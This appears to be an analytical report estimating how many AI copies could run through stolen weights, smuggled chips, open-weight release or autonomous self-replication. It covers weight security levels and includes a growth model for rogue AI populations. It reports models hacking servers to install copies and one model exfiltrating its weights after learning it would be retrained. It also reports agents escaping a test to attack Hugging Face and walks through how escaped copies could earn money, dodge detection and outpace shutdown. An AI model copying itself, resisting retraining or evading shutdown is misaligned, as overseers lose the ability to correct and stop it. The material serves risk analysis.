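Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers on OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, someone with stolen weights and 1,000 H100-equivalents could run about 15,000 digital workers on tasks the stolen model can do.

This figure is as uncertain as the original estimate. The range of 400,000 to around 300 million workers works out to between 0.8 and 625 workers per H100-equivalent, so the thief's 15,000 could be as few as 800 or as many as 625,000.

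Even the central rate overestimates how many copies a very small group could run. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone would need 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A thief with a single eight-chip server couldn't run it properly. A small group would also struggle to keep its chips as busy as OpenAI does with millions of users.

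A thief could run the copies on rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are commercially available to rent, though many presumably have customers already. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour each, 1,000 H100s would cost about $26 million a year, which a large criminal group or a small state could afford.

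### Who has enough chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so part of China's stock arrived illegally.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and similar to what xAI had at the time. At 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, the smuggled chips could run about 9.6 million workers.

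The estimate combines two methods:

- Diversion: indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply chains. The calculation discounts these for doubtful allegations, then assumes that between 10% and 80% of all smuggling comes to light. The median result is 530,000.
- Resale: journalists have found dozens of vendors selling banned chips inside China. Multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sells gives a median of 700,000, but sales per vendor could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

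Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the chips documented in the first method. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. The evidence on Megaspeed is a gap between the number of chips it imported and the number in its data centres.

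Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a lot for one route, so an estimate of several hundred thousand for all routes is plausible.

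Smuggled chips are only part of the computing power Chinese organisations can use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027. About a million of the 2026 total is foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's figures imply only about 2 million inside China at the end of 2025. The later date and the rented chips explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

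Counting in H100-equivalents also understates China's capacity to run models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip that is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 million workers at 15 per H100-equivalent. But an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. If each H20 could run as many workers as an H100, the total would be 22 million.

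### What Huawei's chips could run

China's own chips are scarcer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose capacity grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

These figures come mostly from satellite images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, analysts measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much electricity the site can use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The cooling capacity of 286 megawatts is similar to the capacity of the electrical substation (304 megawatts) and somewhat above that of the backup generators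 (230 megawatts), so the power estimate is probably sound. The number of chips is less certain, because nobody outside can see how full the racks are.

A leak would matter especially to a company that has too few chips to train a leading model. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Horinger's projections imply that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100. The 16,000 chips could therefore run about 110,000 workers if someone else had already trained the model.

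The table applies the same rate to each of these stocks. The last column uses the full interval from the OpenAI estimate but doesn't include uncertainty about the chips.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Workers at about 15 each | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group | 1,000 | 15,000 | 800–625,000 |
| DeepSeek's offer from Huawei | 7,800 | 110,000 | 6,500–4.9 million |
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 1.2 million | 68,000–51 million |
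| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 9.6 million | 550,000–410 million |
| Available to China in 2026, including rented chips | 4.6 million | 67 million | 3.8 million–2.9 billion |

Huawei is unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold over those two years, so Huawei's chips may run more long-context agents than their share of computing power suggests.

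### Expensive inference as a safeguard

Ord argues that inference scaling makes stolen weights less valuable. In his example, training compute stays near GPT-5's level while models use 100 times more compute per task. A thief gets the weights for free but still has to pay for the compute to run them.

If a model costs $1 billion to train and $100 million to run for a year at the scale the thief wants, stealing the weights saves the thief 91% of the total. If running costs rise 100-fold, to $10 billion, the theft saves only 9%. The thief with 1,000 H100-equivalents could then run 150 workers instead of 15,000, and at $3 an hour per chip, each worker would cost $180,000 a year instead of $1,800.

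The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. If users have to supply vast amounts of computation to run them, these models become less useful and less worrying as a way for dangerous capabilities to spread.

Ord notes that the argument applies mainly to thieves who want a workforce. Someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as finding information needed to obtain a biological weapon, doesn't need many copies. At the $3,000 a task that o3's strongest setting cost on visual puzzles, 100 tasks would cost $300,000. Inference scaling also means more models could give this help, because a weaker model may reach the necessary level with more computation.

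Some evidence suggests that leading models can be expensive to run when they first appear. In draft announcements it accidentally published in March 2026, Anthropic called its Claude Mythos model "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that it was trying to make the model much more efficient before a general release, so anyone who stole the first version would have missed those improvements.

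Falling costs weaken this protection, but more slowly for a thief than for the market as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has recently fallen 13-fold a year. If that continues, it would cancel a 100-fold cost increase in under two years. Most of the fall comes from new models, though, which don't make the stolen one cheaper to run. Cheaper chips alone, at the current 49% more performance per dollar each year, would take more than 11 years to cancel the increase, although better serving software would shorten that. A thief who can only run models may therefore find the stolen one expensive until someone else releases a cheaper, equally good model.

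### Distillation

A thief who can also train models can get around this by distilling the stolen model into one that needs less compute to run. The stolen model then has to run only long enough to produce the training examples.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones in January 2025. At 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 8 billion tokens. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI work out to about 40 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent, so a thief with 1,000 H100-equivalents could produce the examples in five hours. Even if each example took 100 times as much computation, producing them would take only 20 days. The smaller model would probably be worse than the original, and the thief would need a good model to start from, but could use an open-weight one. A model's high computing requirements are therefore a weak defence against a thief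 who knows how to distil it.

A company can distill a rival's model without stealing its weights, by collecting the model's answers through the rival's ordinary paid service. In July 2026, senior US officials accused Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale and called it "stealing". China's embassy said the accusations against Moonshot were entirely unfounded.

Nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation, as Transformer points out. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate for Chinese developers in general. The institute calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about half, to 6.5 months. If the institute simply attributed the entire gap between the expected and actual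 leads to distillation, its estimate of distillation's effect is too high, because good Chinese research would also reduce the lead.

Distillation also copies some abilities better than others. A joint US and UK assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyberattack and defence than the latest American models. Someone who stole one of those models would have its full cyber abilities immediately. Having the weights would also make distillation easier, since no provider could limit requests, hide the model's reasoning or close the account.

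### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their weights deliberately. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If an open-weight model matched the first AGI four months later, anyone with enough chips could run it, and the first developer's chips would no longer limit the number of copies. The 9 million rentable H100-equivalents alone could run about 130 million workers at the rate used above.

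The lag for AGI could well be longer. Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity suggests that an overall measure can hide larger gaps in particular skills. Chips are also becoming harder to get for the companies behind many of the best open models. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* predicts that new US restrictions will hurt DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai most, since they lack the stockpiles and other income of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. And a developer might decide that its AGI was too valuable or too dangerous to publish.

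A developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't install a safety update on other people's machines or see what the model is doing there. Nobody could halt all use of a widely downloaded model the way OpenAI halted internal use of its frontier models in September 2026. A government could still prohibit companies from offering the model as a service, which would reduce its use, but private copies would remain.

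Supporters of open release say it lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs and keep using it if its developer raises prices or goes out of business. They also say competition keeps prices down, and Chinese open-weight models have often been among the most used on OpenRouter. Researchers benefit too, because tests of how many agents a machine can serve depend on models that anyone can install. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that two open letters appeared that summer, one on the importance of open-weight models and another calling for controls on the pace of AI development.

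The Hugging Face incident illustrates the case for open weights. Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on commercial models usually block the necessary questions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). Attackers also benefit from the missing safeguards, but a defender who can't get special access to a commercial model may have no good alternative.

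A rule that treats all open models alike would be hard to justify. Publishing a model well below the frontier has real benefits and adds little to what attackers can already do. But before releasing a model that could do most professional work, a developer would have to be confident that the model was safe, because the developer would have no way to correct a mistake afterwards.

### Keeping the weights secret

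The best-known leaks of weights came from people who had received the file legitimately. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on the internet, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. None of these models was as strong as the best of its time.

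In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because a content management system made uploaded files public by default. The documents described a model but did not include its weights. Companies usually store weights in separate systems, so the error is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects them. It is hard to know whether anyone has stolen a leading model, since the thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might not notice.

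In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, defined five levels of security for weights according to the kind of attack that each should be able to stop:

1. Amateur attempts.
2. Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers.
3. Attacks by organised criminals and by insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. The highest-priority operations of those same agencies.

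RAND thought that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time without help from governments. Google DeepMind used these levels in its 2025 safety framework and recommended stronger protection for models that could automate AI research than for most other dangerous models. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter standard with Claude Opus 4, meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers but not the most sophisticated state operations. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, a 500-gigabyte file would take more than four days to copy instead of an hour, which gives staff more time to notice.

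A standard of this kind stops the attackers who could run the fewest copies. Criminals might have a thousand chips, while a major state could use hundreds of thousands, along with companies skilled enough to distil the stolen model. Stopping criminals is very valuable if the main concern is someone asking a stolen model for help with a weapon. To keep a rival from running a workforce of millions of copies, developers would need at least RAND's fourth security level.

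## Systems that copy themselves: tests and models

A thief who steals weights still has to find chips and set the model up on them, but an AI system might one day do both itself. Autonomous replication means that a system obtains computing power, installs its own weights on it and keeps running without its developer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a strict standard, requiring the agent to deploy "a complete, functional replica of itself", including the software around the weights, on other machines without human supervision.

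Developers create copies all the time, but they choose the machines and can switch the copies off. An agent that opens ten more sessions on its developer's servers has therefore not replicated in this sense. Neither has an agent that spreads only its instructions and tools while every copy relies on a commercial model, because the provider can close the accounts. The case is less clear when a criminal deliberately releases a self-copying system, because a person starts the copying, as with a theft, but perhaps nobody can stop it afterwards.

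*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety group Palisade Research, distinguishes the capability to replicate from the propensity to try. Most of the evidence is about capability.

### Scores on the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark RepliBench (2025) breaks self-replication into skills and tests each separately. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining money, computing power and model weights, installing the weights on new machines and keeping access to those machines. In some tasks, the model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in others it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

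Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. This is a lenient measure, because a 7% chance of success on each attempt is enough if the attempts are independent.

On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The institute warns that the tasks simplify real actions. In late 2025, it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

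A system that must complete four stages in sequence, and succeeds at each 60% of the time, gets through all four in only 13% of attempts. But it can try again if nobody notices the failure, so a low success rate is reassuring only if failed attempts lead to detection.

### Tests of the whole process

An early claim of complete replication came from Fudan University in Shanghai. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that in ten trials, a Llama model from Meta made a working copy of itself 50% of the time and a Qwen model from Alibaba 90% of the time. If each model had ten trials, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 24–76% and 60–98%. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the software to do it. In a later test by the group, a smaller Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time, but it had direct access to the target machine, so it didn't need to break in.

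Air and colleagues' tests also required models to break into a server. In each run, a model had to find a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable website, get control of the server behind it, and set up a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
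| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own. Opus 4.6's score therefore measures how well it can install a model on a hacked server, which is only part of copying itself. The first column better shows what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, because such a model's refusals are easy to train away.

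Qwen3.6-27B also spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one instruction at the start and no help after that. If each step had a 33% chance of success, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The chain is good evidence that the process can repeat, but it can't reliably show how often that would happen.

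Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and colleagues largely accept this. Their servers each had one easy weakness and none of the usual defences, and the models knew the target's address. Outside the tests, a system would have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, and they didn't test it.

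O'Reilly also doubts that a system could send 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every machine it attacked without someone noticing. This objection is persuasive for an ordinary office network but less so for networks with suitable chips, because companies that run AI models routinely move files of this size. A model like Qwen3.6-27B also needs only about a quarter as much space.

### Copies on household devices

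In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) avoided the shortage of suitable servers by looking at cheap internet-connected devices. In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, completed the whole process, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

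These tests were simplified too. Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. *Claude团队又搞事*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight target machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. But the model it installed on them had only 8 billion parameters. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments don't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

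The critics are right about the definition. A strong model may install a weak one that can't repeat the process, and the spread then stops when someone switches off the strong one. The experiments are more relevant to deliberate misuse, because a criminal could pay to keep the strong model running.

An academic prototype from 2026 comes closer to the definition. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes it as a computer virus that runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the machines it has taken over and uses the model to decide how to infect more machines.

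The household-device study also estimated how many copies of a model could run on hijacked devices. The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes costing $55 each, and it generated 0.39 tokens a second. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had over 2 million machines at its peak, which would be enough for about 133,000 copies at 15 machines per copy.

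These copies would do very little work. One copy would write about 34,000 tokens a day, compared with the 800,000 to 8 million that GPT-5 needs for a day's software work. The copy would therefore need 24 to 240 days to do a day's work, even if it used tokens as efficiently as GPT-5. All 133,000 together would match between 560 and 5,600 people. (华尔街见闻 gives their total output as 80,000 tokens a second, or about 40 H100s, but 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens a second would produce only 52,000.)

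### Whether systems try

The UK AI Security Institute defines self-replication as a model creating new copies of itself without an explicit prompt. The tests above don't meet that definition, since researchers asked the models to copy themselves. As of late 2025, the institute had seen no spontaneous attempts.

In some experiments, models have tried to copy themselves without being directly asked to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

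An agent may copy itself in such tests because copies help it do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses two such scenarios. In one, the agent has to balance the load on an AI service. In the other, an automated process keeps shutting down the services the agent has deployed. Neither scenario requires the agent to have survival as a goal. Nor did the July attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were trying to pass a test. A system could start to replicate for a similarly ordinary reason.

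Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release. These changes are hard to justify given rising scores alone, though a developer could argue that protecting weights against theft also makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere.

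### How a rogue population could support itself

In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a population would need an income, somewhere to run, and a way to replace copies faster than people removed them.

A copy could start with a small income. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100, an older Nvidia chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1–2 an hour. A copy that earned slightly more than its rent by selling programming or customer support would have money left over to start another. Fraud might pay better, but victims would report it and investigators could follow the payments.

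A rogue population of AI systems would probably have to rent its chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent, which sets an upper limit on how many the population could rent. The systems could also hijack data-centre chips if they found vulnerable servers, but household devices would add almost nothing.

Shutting the population down could be hard because each copy would carry its own weights. Authorities would have to find every copy, in whatever country it was running. Cloud companies could help with copies on rented servers, since they keep billing records and can cut off customers, but they would first have to recognise the copies. In the Palisade experiments, the models set up their replicas with different file locations, settings and transfer methods, so there was no single pattern to search for.

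### The growth condition

Suppose each copy has some income left after paying for its own chips, and spends all of it on new copies. Then:

daily growth rate = (daily surplus per copy ÷ cost of starting a copy) − share of copies shut down each day

The population grows if the first term is larger than the second.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the surplus is $0.50 an hour and the start-up cost is $336. Each copy saves $12 a day, so 28 copies can pay for one new copy every day. The population grows by 1/28, or about 3.6%, a day and doubles in 20 days. If people shut down more than 3.6% of the copies each day, the population shrinks. A copy has to survive 28 days on average to pay for its replacement.

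The table starts with 1,000 copies.

| Share shut down each day | Copies after 100 days |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33,000 |
| 2% | 4,800 |
| 3.6% | about 1,000 |
| 5% | 240 |
| 10% | 1 |

Small changes in the shutdown rate have large effects, so steady enforcement works better than an occasional purge. If authorities did nothing for 100 days and then removed 90% of the copies at once, 3,300 would remain, over three times as many as at the start.

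Early action is also far more effective. If new copies and shutdowns happen at random, the chance that the whole population dies out is:

(shutdown rate ÷ rate of new copies)^(number of copies at the start)

If 2% of copies are shut down each day, there is a 56% chance that a single escaped copy and all its descendants will eventually be shut down. If ten copies escape, the chance is 0.3%.

The start-up cost of $336 equals a week's rent at $2 an hour, and the surplus of $0.50 is 25% of the rent. If starting a copy always costs a week's rent, the growth rate is this margin divided by seven days, whatever the size of the model. A model that needs 18 H100s would cost $54 an hour at $3 per chip, so it would need a surplus of $13.50 an hour to grow just as fast. It would be much easier to stop, however, because the same money would support far fewer copies, each occupying a conspicuous block of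 chips. An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks that a system as powerful as Claude Mythos can't yet replicate because it needs too many resources.

Systems that hijack machines pay no rent, so the rate of successful break-ins replaces the first term of the condition. Air and colleagues saw Qwen3.5-122B succeed in 6% of runs when each copy had to launch the next one itself. At one attempt an hour, each copy would produce 1.4 new ones a day. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that their study cites. If companies removed copies at that pace, about 7% would disappear each day. That would shrink the population in the rental example, but it would barely slow the hijackers until they ran out of vulnerable servers. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies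 on household devices to double over days, which could also outpace removal at that rate.

### What would limit growth

Competition could stop rogue copies from multiplying even if nobody shut them down. Anyone could download the same open-weight model, rent the same chip and sell the same work as a rogue copy, so the price of that work would fall towards the cost of producing it. Large providers would have lower costs because they keep their chips busier.

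In the example, the copy earns $2.50 an hour and pays $2 in rent, so a 20% fall in the price of its work removes the surplus. If rents stay the same, this takes about five months when the price of a given level of ability falls 1.7-fold a year, as in Zhu's index, and about a month at the 13-fold annual rate that Epoch AI found on benchmarks. A stolen model that was better than anything on sale could earn more, but only until developers released something as good. Income from crime would fall less, but copies would be shut down at a higher rate.

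A shortage of chips would have the same effect by raising rents. If the population in the example grew without interruption and each copy used one rented chip, 1,000 copies would become 9 million in less than nine months. Long before that, they would be competing with every AI company for chips, and a 25% rise in rents would wipe out their surplus.

Identity checks by cloud providers would raise the cost of starting a copy. If each new account cost an extra $336, growth would halve to 1.8% a day. Checks could also lead to copies being shut down in batches, because a provider that finds one false account can search for others with the same payment details. How well the checks would work is uncertain. RepliBench includes passing identity checks among its skills, and leading models did best at the tasks in that area, though the tasks were simplified.

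### Multiply first or improve first

A system with spare income could spend it on more copies or on becoming more capable. Economists describe a similar choice in families, where for most of history parents gained more by having extra children than by educating the ones they had.

A system has reason to multiply before training a more capable successor, because copying is cheap and predictable. A new copy would probably share the old one's aims, but the system can't be sure that a successor would, for the same reasons that human developers can't. Training is also expensive. The largest run projected for 2025 would have needed about 70,000 H100s for 100 days, which costs roughly $500 million at $3 per GPU-hour. If 70,000 of the copies in the example stopped multiplying and pooled their surplus, they would need 600 days to save that much.

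The argument for improving before copying is that an unimproved copy quickly loses its value. If its surplus disappears within months, making more copies only delays the population's end. Improvement doesn't always require a large training run. In Anthropic's experiments, passing debugging notes from one generation to the next raised the success rate from 45% to as much as 84% without changing the weights, according to 华尔街见闻. A rogue population could also switch to better open-weight models as others release them. But a new model might not share the old one's aims, so for the old system, switching could amount to being replaced.

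Copies might also improve through natural selection. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small models can replicate with random changes, and that selection improves them, adapts them to narrow tasks and reduces their mutation rate. Unlike any organism, a language model can lower that rate to zero, at which point it may stop evolving. Hintze also tested replication in which a model trains its offspring on its own output, and concluded that this is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model.

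Whether a system improves itself or copies itself first probably depends on where it is running. Inside a developer, it has access to large clusters and to staff who want it to improve. Outside, it would have scattered rented chips and a limited budget, which favour copying. A system could also do both, by improving inside the company and escaping later. It would then have a better product to sell and so a larger surplus per copy, but each copy would also need more chips.

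## Competition between developers and rules on the total

Escaped copies would have to compete for chips with AI companies, which already compete with one another. When a second developer builds an AGI, it adds a new kind of system with its own weights and faults, but the total number of copies rises only if the developer uses chips that weren't already running an AGI. If the first developer had already rented every available chip, the second could take over some of them without changing the total.

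### The fourfold multiplier

Stewart Hunter and Taylor multiply their estimates by four to allow for several AGI projects. That factor would be right if there were four projects with equal numbers of chips and each used only its own. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five leading American developers used in December 2025. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.) The last column gives the factor by which the number of copies would rise if the developer in that row built the first AGI and the other four then caught up, assuming all five ran the same number of copies per chip.

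| First developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 3.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10 |

Four is therefore a reasonable multiplier if OpenAI or Google DeepMind comes first, and too low otherwise. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other uses. Anthropic's figure includes chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude. OpenAI's figure excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft, which Epoch AI thinks could raise it by as much as 25%.

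Developers can also rent chips to their rivals. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half of what SpaceXAI had in December. If both companies had an AGI, the deal would change whose copies ran on those chips but not the number of copies.

The first developer's share of the world's computing power also limits the multiplier. If that share is a quarter, any number of rivals can raise the number of copies at most fourfold. OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the multiplier would have been at most about 7 to 10 if OpenAI had been the first developer.

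That ceiling will fall if the leaders keep growing faster than everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. They have 40% of the total after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they split the 80% equally, the second AGI project would double the number of copies, and all the other chips in the world could raise that doubled number by only a quarter. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last, because once the leaders had most of the chips, total investment would have to more than double every year from around $1 trillion to sustain it.

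Stewart Hunter and Taylor multiply by a further factor of two to account for training ending. Using both factors is hard to justify, because a developer with close rivals has a strong reason to keep training. Both would apply only if something stopped all developers from training at once, such as a government pause.

### Could one developer outbid everyone?

Byrnes argued that a company with the only AGI could outbid all other customers for the world's remaining chips. Many chips would be available to bid for, since even the five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, image and video generation, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

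Epoch AI puts the total in operation at about 16 million H100-equivalents, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. At $3 an hour each, renting the 14 million that OpenAI didn't use would cost about $370 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Bidding for them would also raise the price. Rents rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks growth at OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI suspects includes a large premium.

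Byrnes's argument is convincing if an AGI needs little computation but weak if it needs a lot, because the amount determines whether the developer could pay such prices. An AI worker that costs about $1,800 a year at the usual rent, as in the example of stolen weights, would cost only $18,000 if the developer paid ten times that rent. If each task took 100 times as much computation, the worker would cost $180,000 a year even at the usual rent, so the developer could barely outbid anyone.

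Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and use much of it for their own products, so some chips aren't for sale at any ordinary price. If Google DeepMind built the first AGI, Google wouldn't need to outbid anyone at first. It had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, so it could raise the number of copies about 2.5 times by reassigning its own chips. But around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, so it would first have to break its contracts with those customers or wait for them to end.

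Stewart Hunter and Taylor expected rivals to keep chips away from an AGI developer. The Colossus deal is evidence against this, since SpaceXAI rented half its chip fleet to a rival when offered enough money. A developer with a cheap AGI would probably rent much of the capacity on the market within a year or two, but contracts and a shortage of cash would keep it from doing so in weeks.

### How many kinds of system

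Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The first was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The paper forecasts 235 such models by 2030 if past trends continue, 61 if investment stalls once the clusters already under construction are built, and 528 if investors become convinced that AI will soon automate most work.

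Most of these models would be far behind the leaders by then. A better measure of serious rivals is the number of new models that use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run. Epoch AI expects 11 of these in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. There would be fewer companies than models, because one company can release several.

The forecast also understates variety because it leaves out secret models and counts a model and its later retrained versions as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count once because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. Retraining can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so one entry could cover both a cautious assistant and a version that someone has retrained for crime. But if all the models shared the same chips, having 235 or 528 of them would not increase the total number of copies.

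### Whether rivals make each other safer

If several rival developers each run a population of AI systems, one developer's systems might help contain another's. The populations have different weights, so they are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. But rivalry might also make each developer less careful.

The disagreement depends on how well developers can contain each other's failures and how much racing raises the risk of failure. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its AGI, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one loses control is almost 10%. If the other four can contain 80% of such failures, the chance of an uncontained failure falls to about 2%, the same as for a single developer with nobody to contain its failures. If racing doubles each developer's chance to 4%, the other four have to contain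 about 90% of failures to keep the overall chance at 2%.

Nobody knows whether rivals could contain that many. A company can't inspect a competitor's data centre, and it may learn of an incident only after the systems have escaped. Different systems might also cooperate against people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of two different models, but both came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

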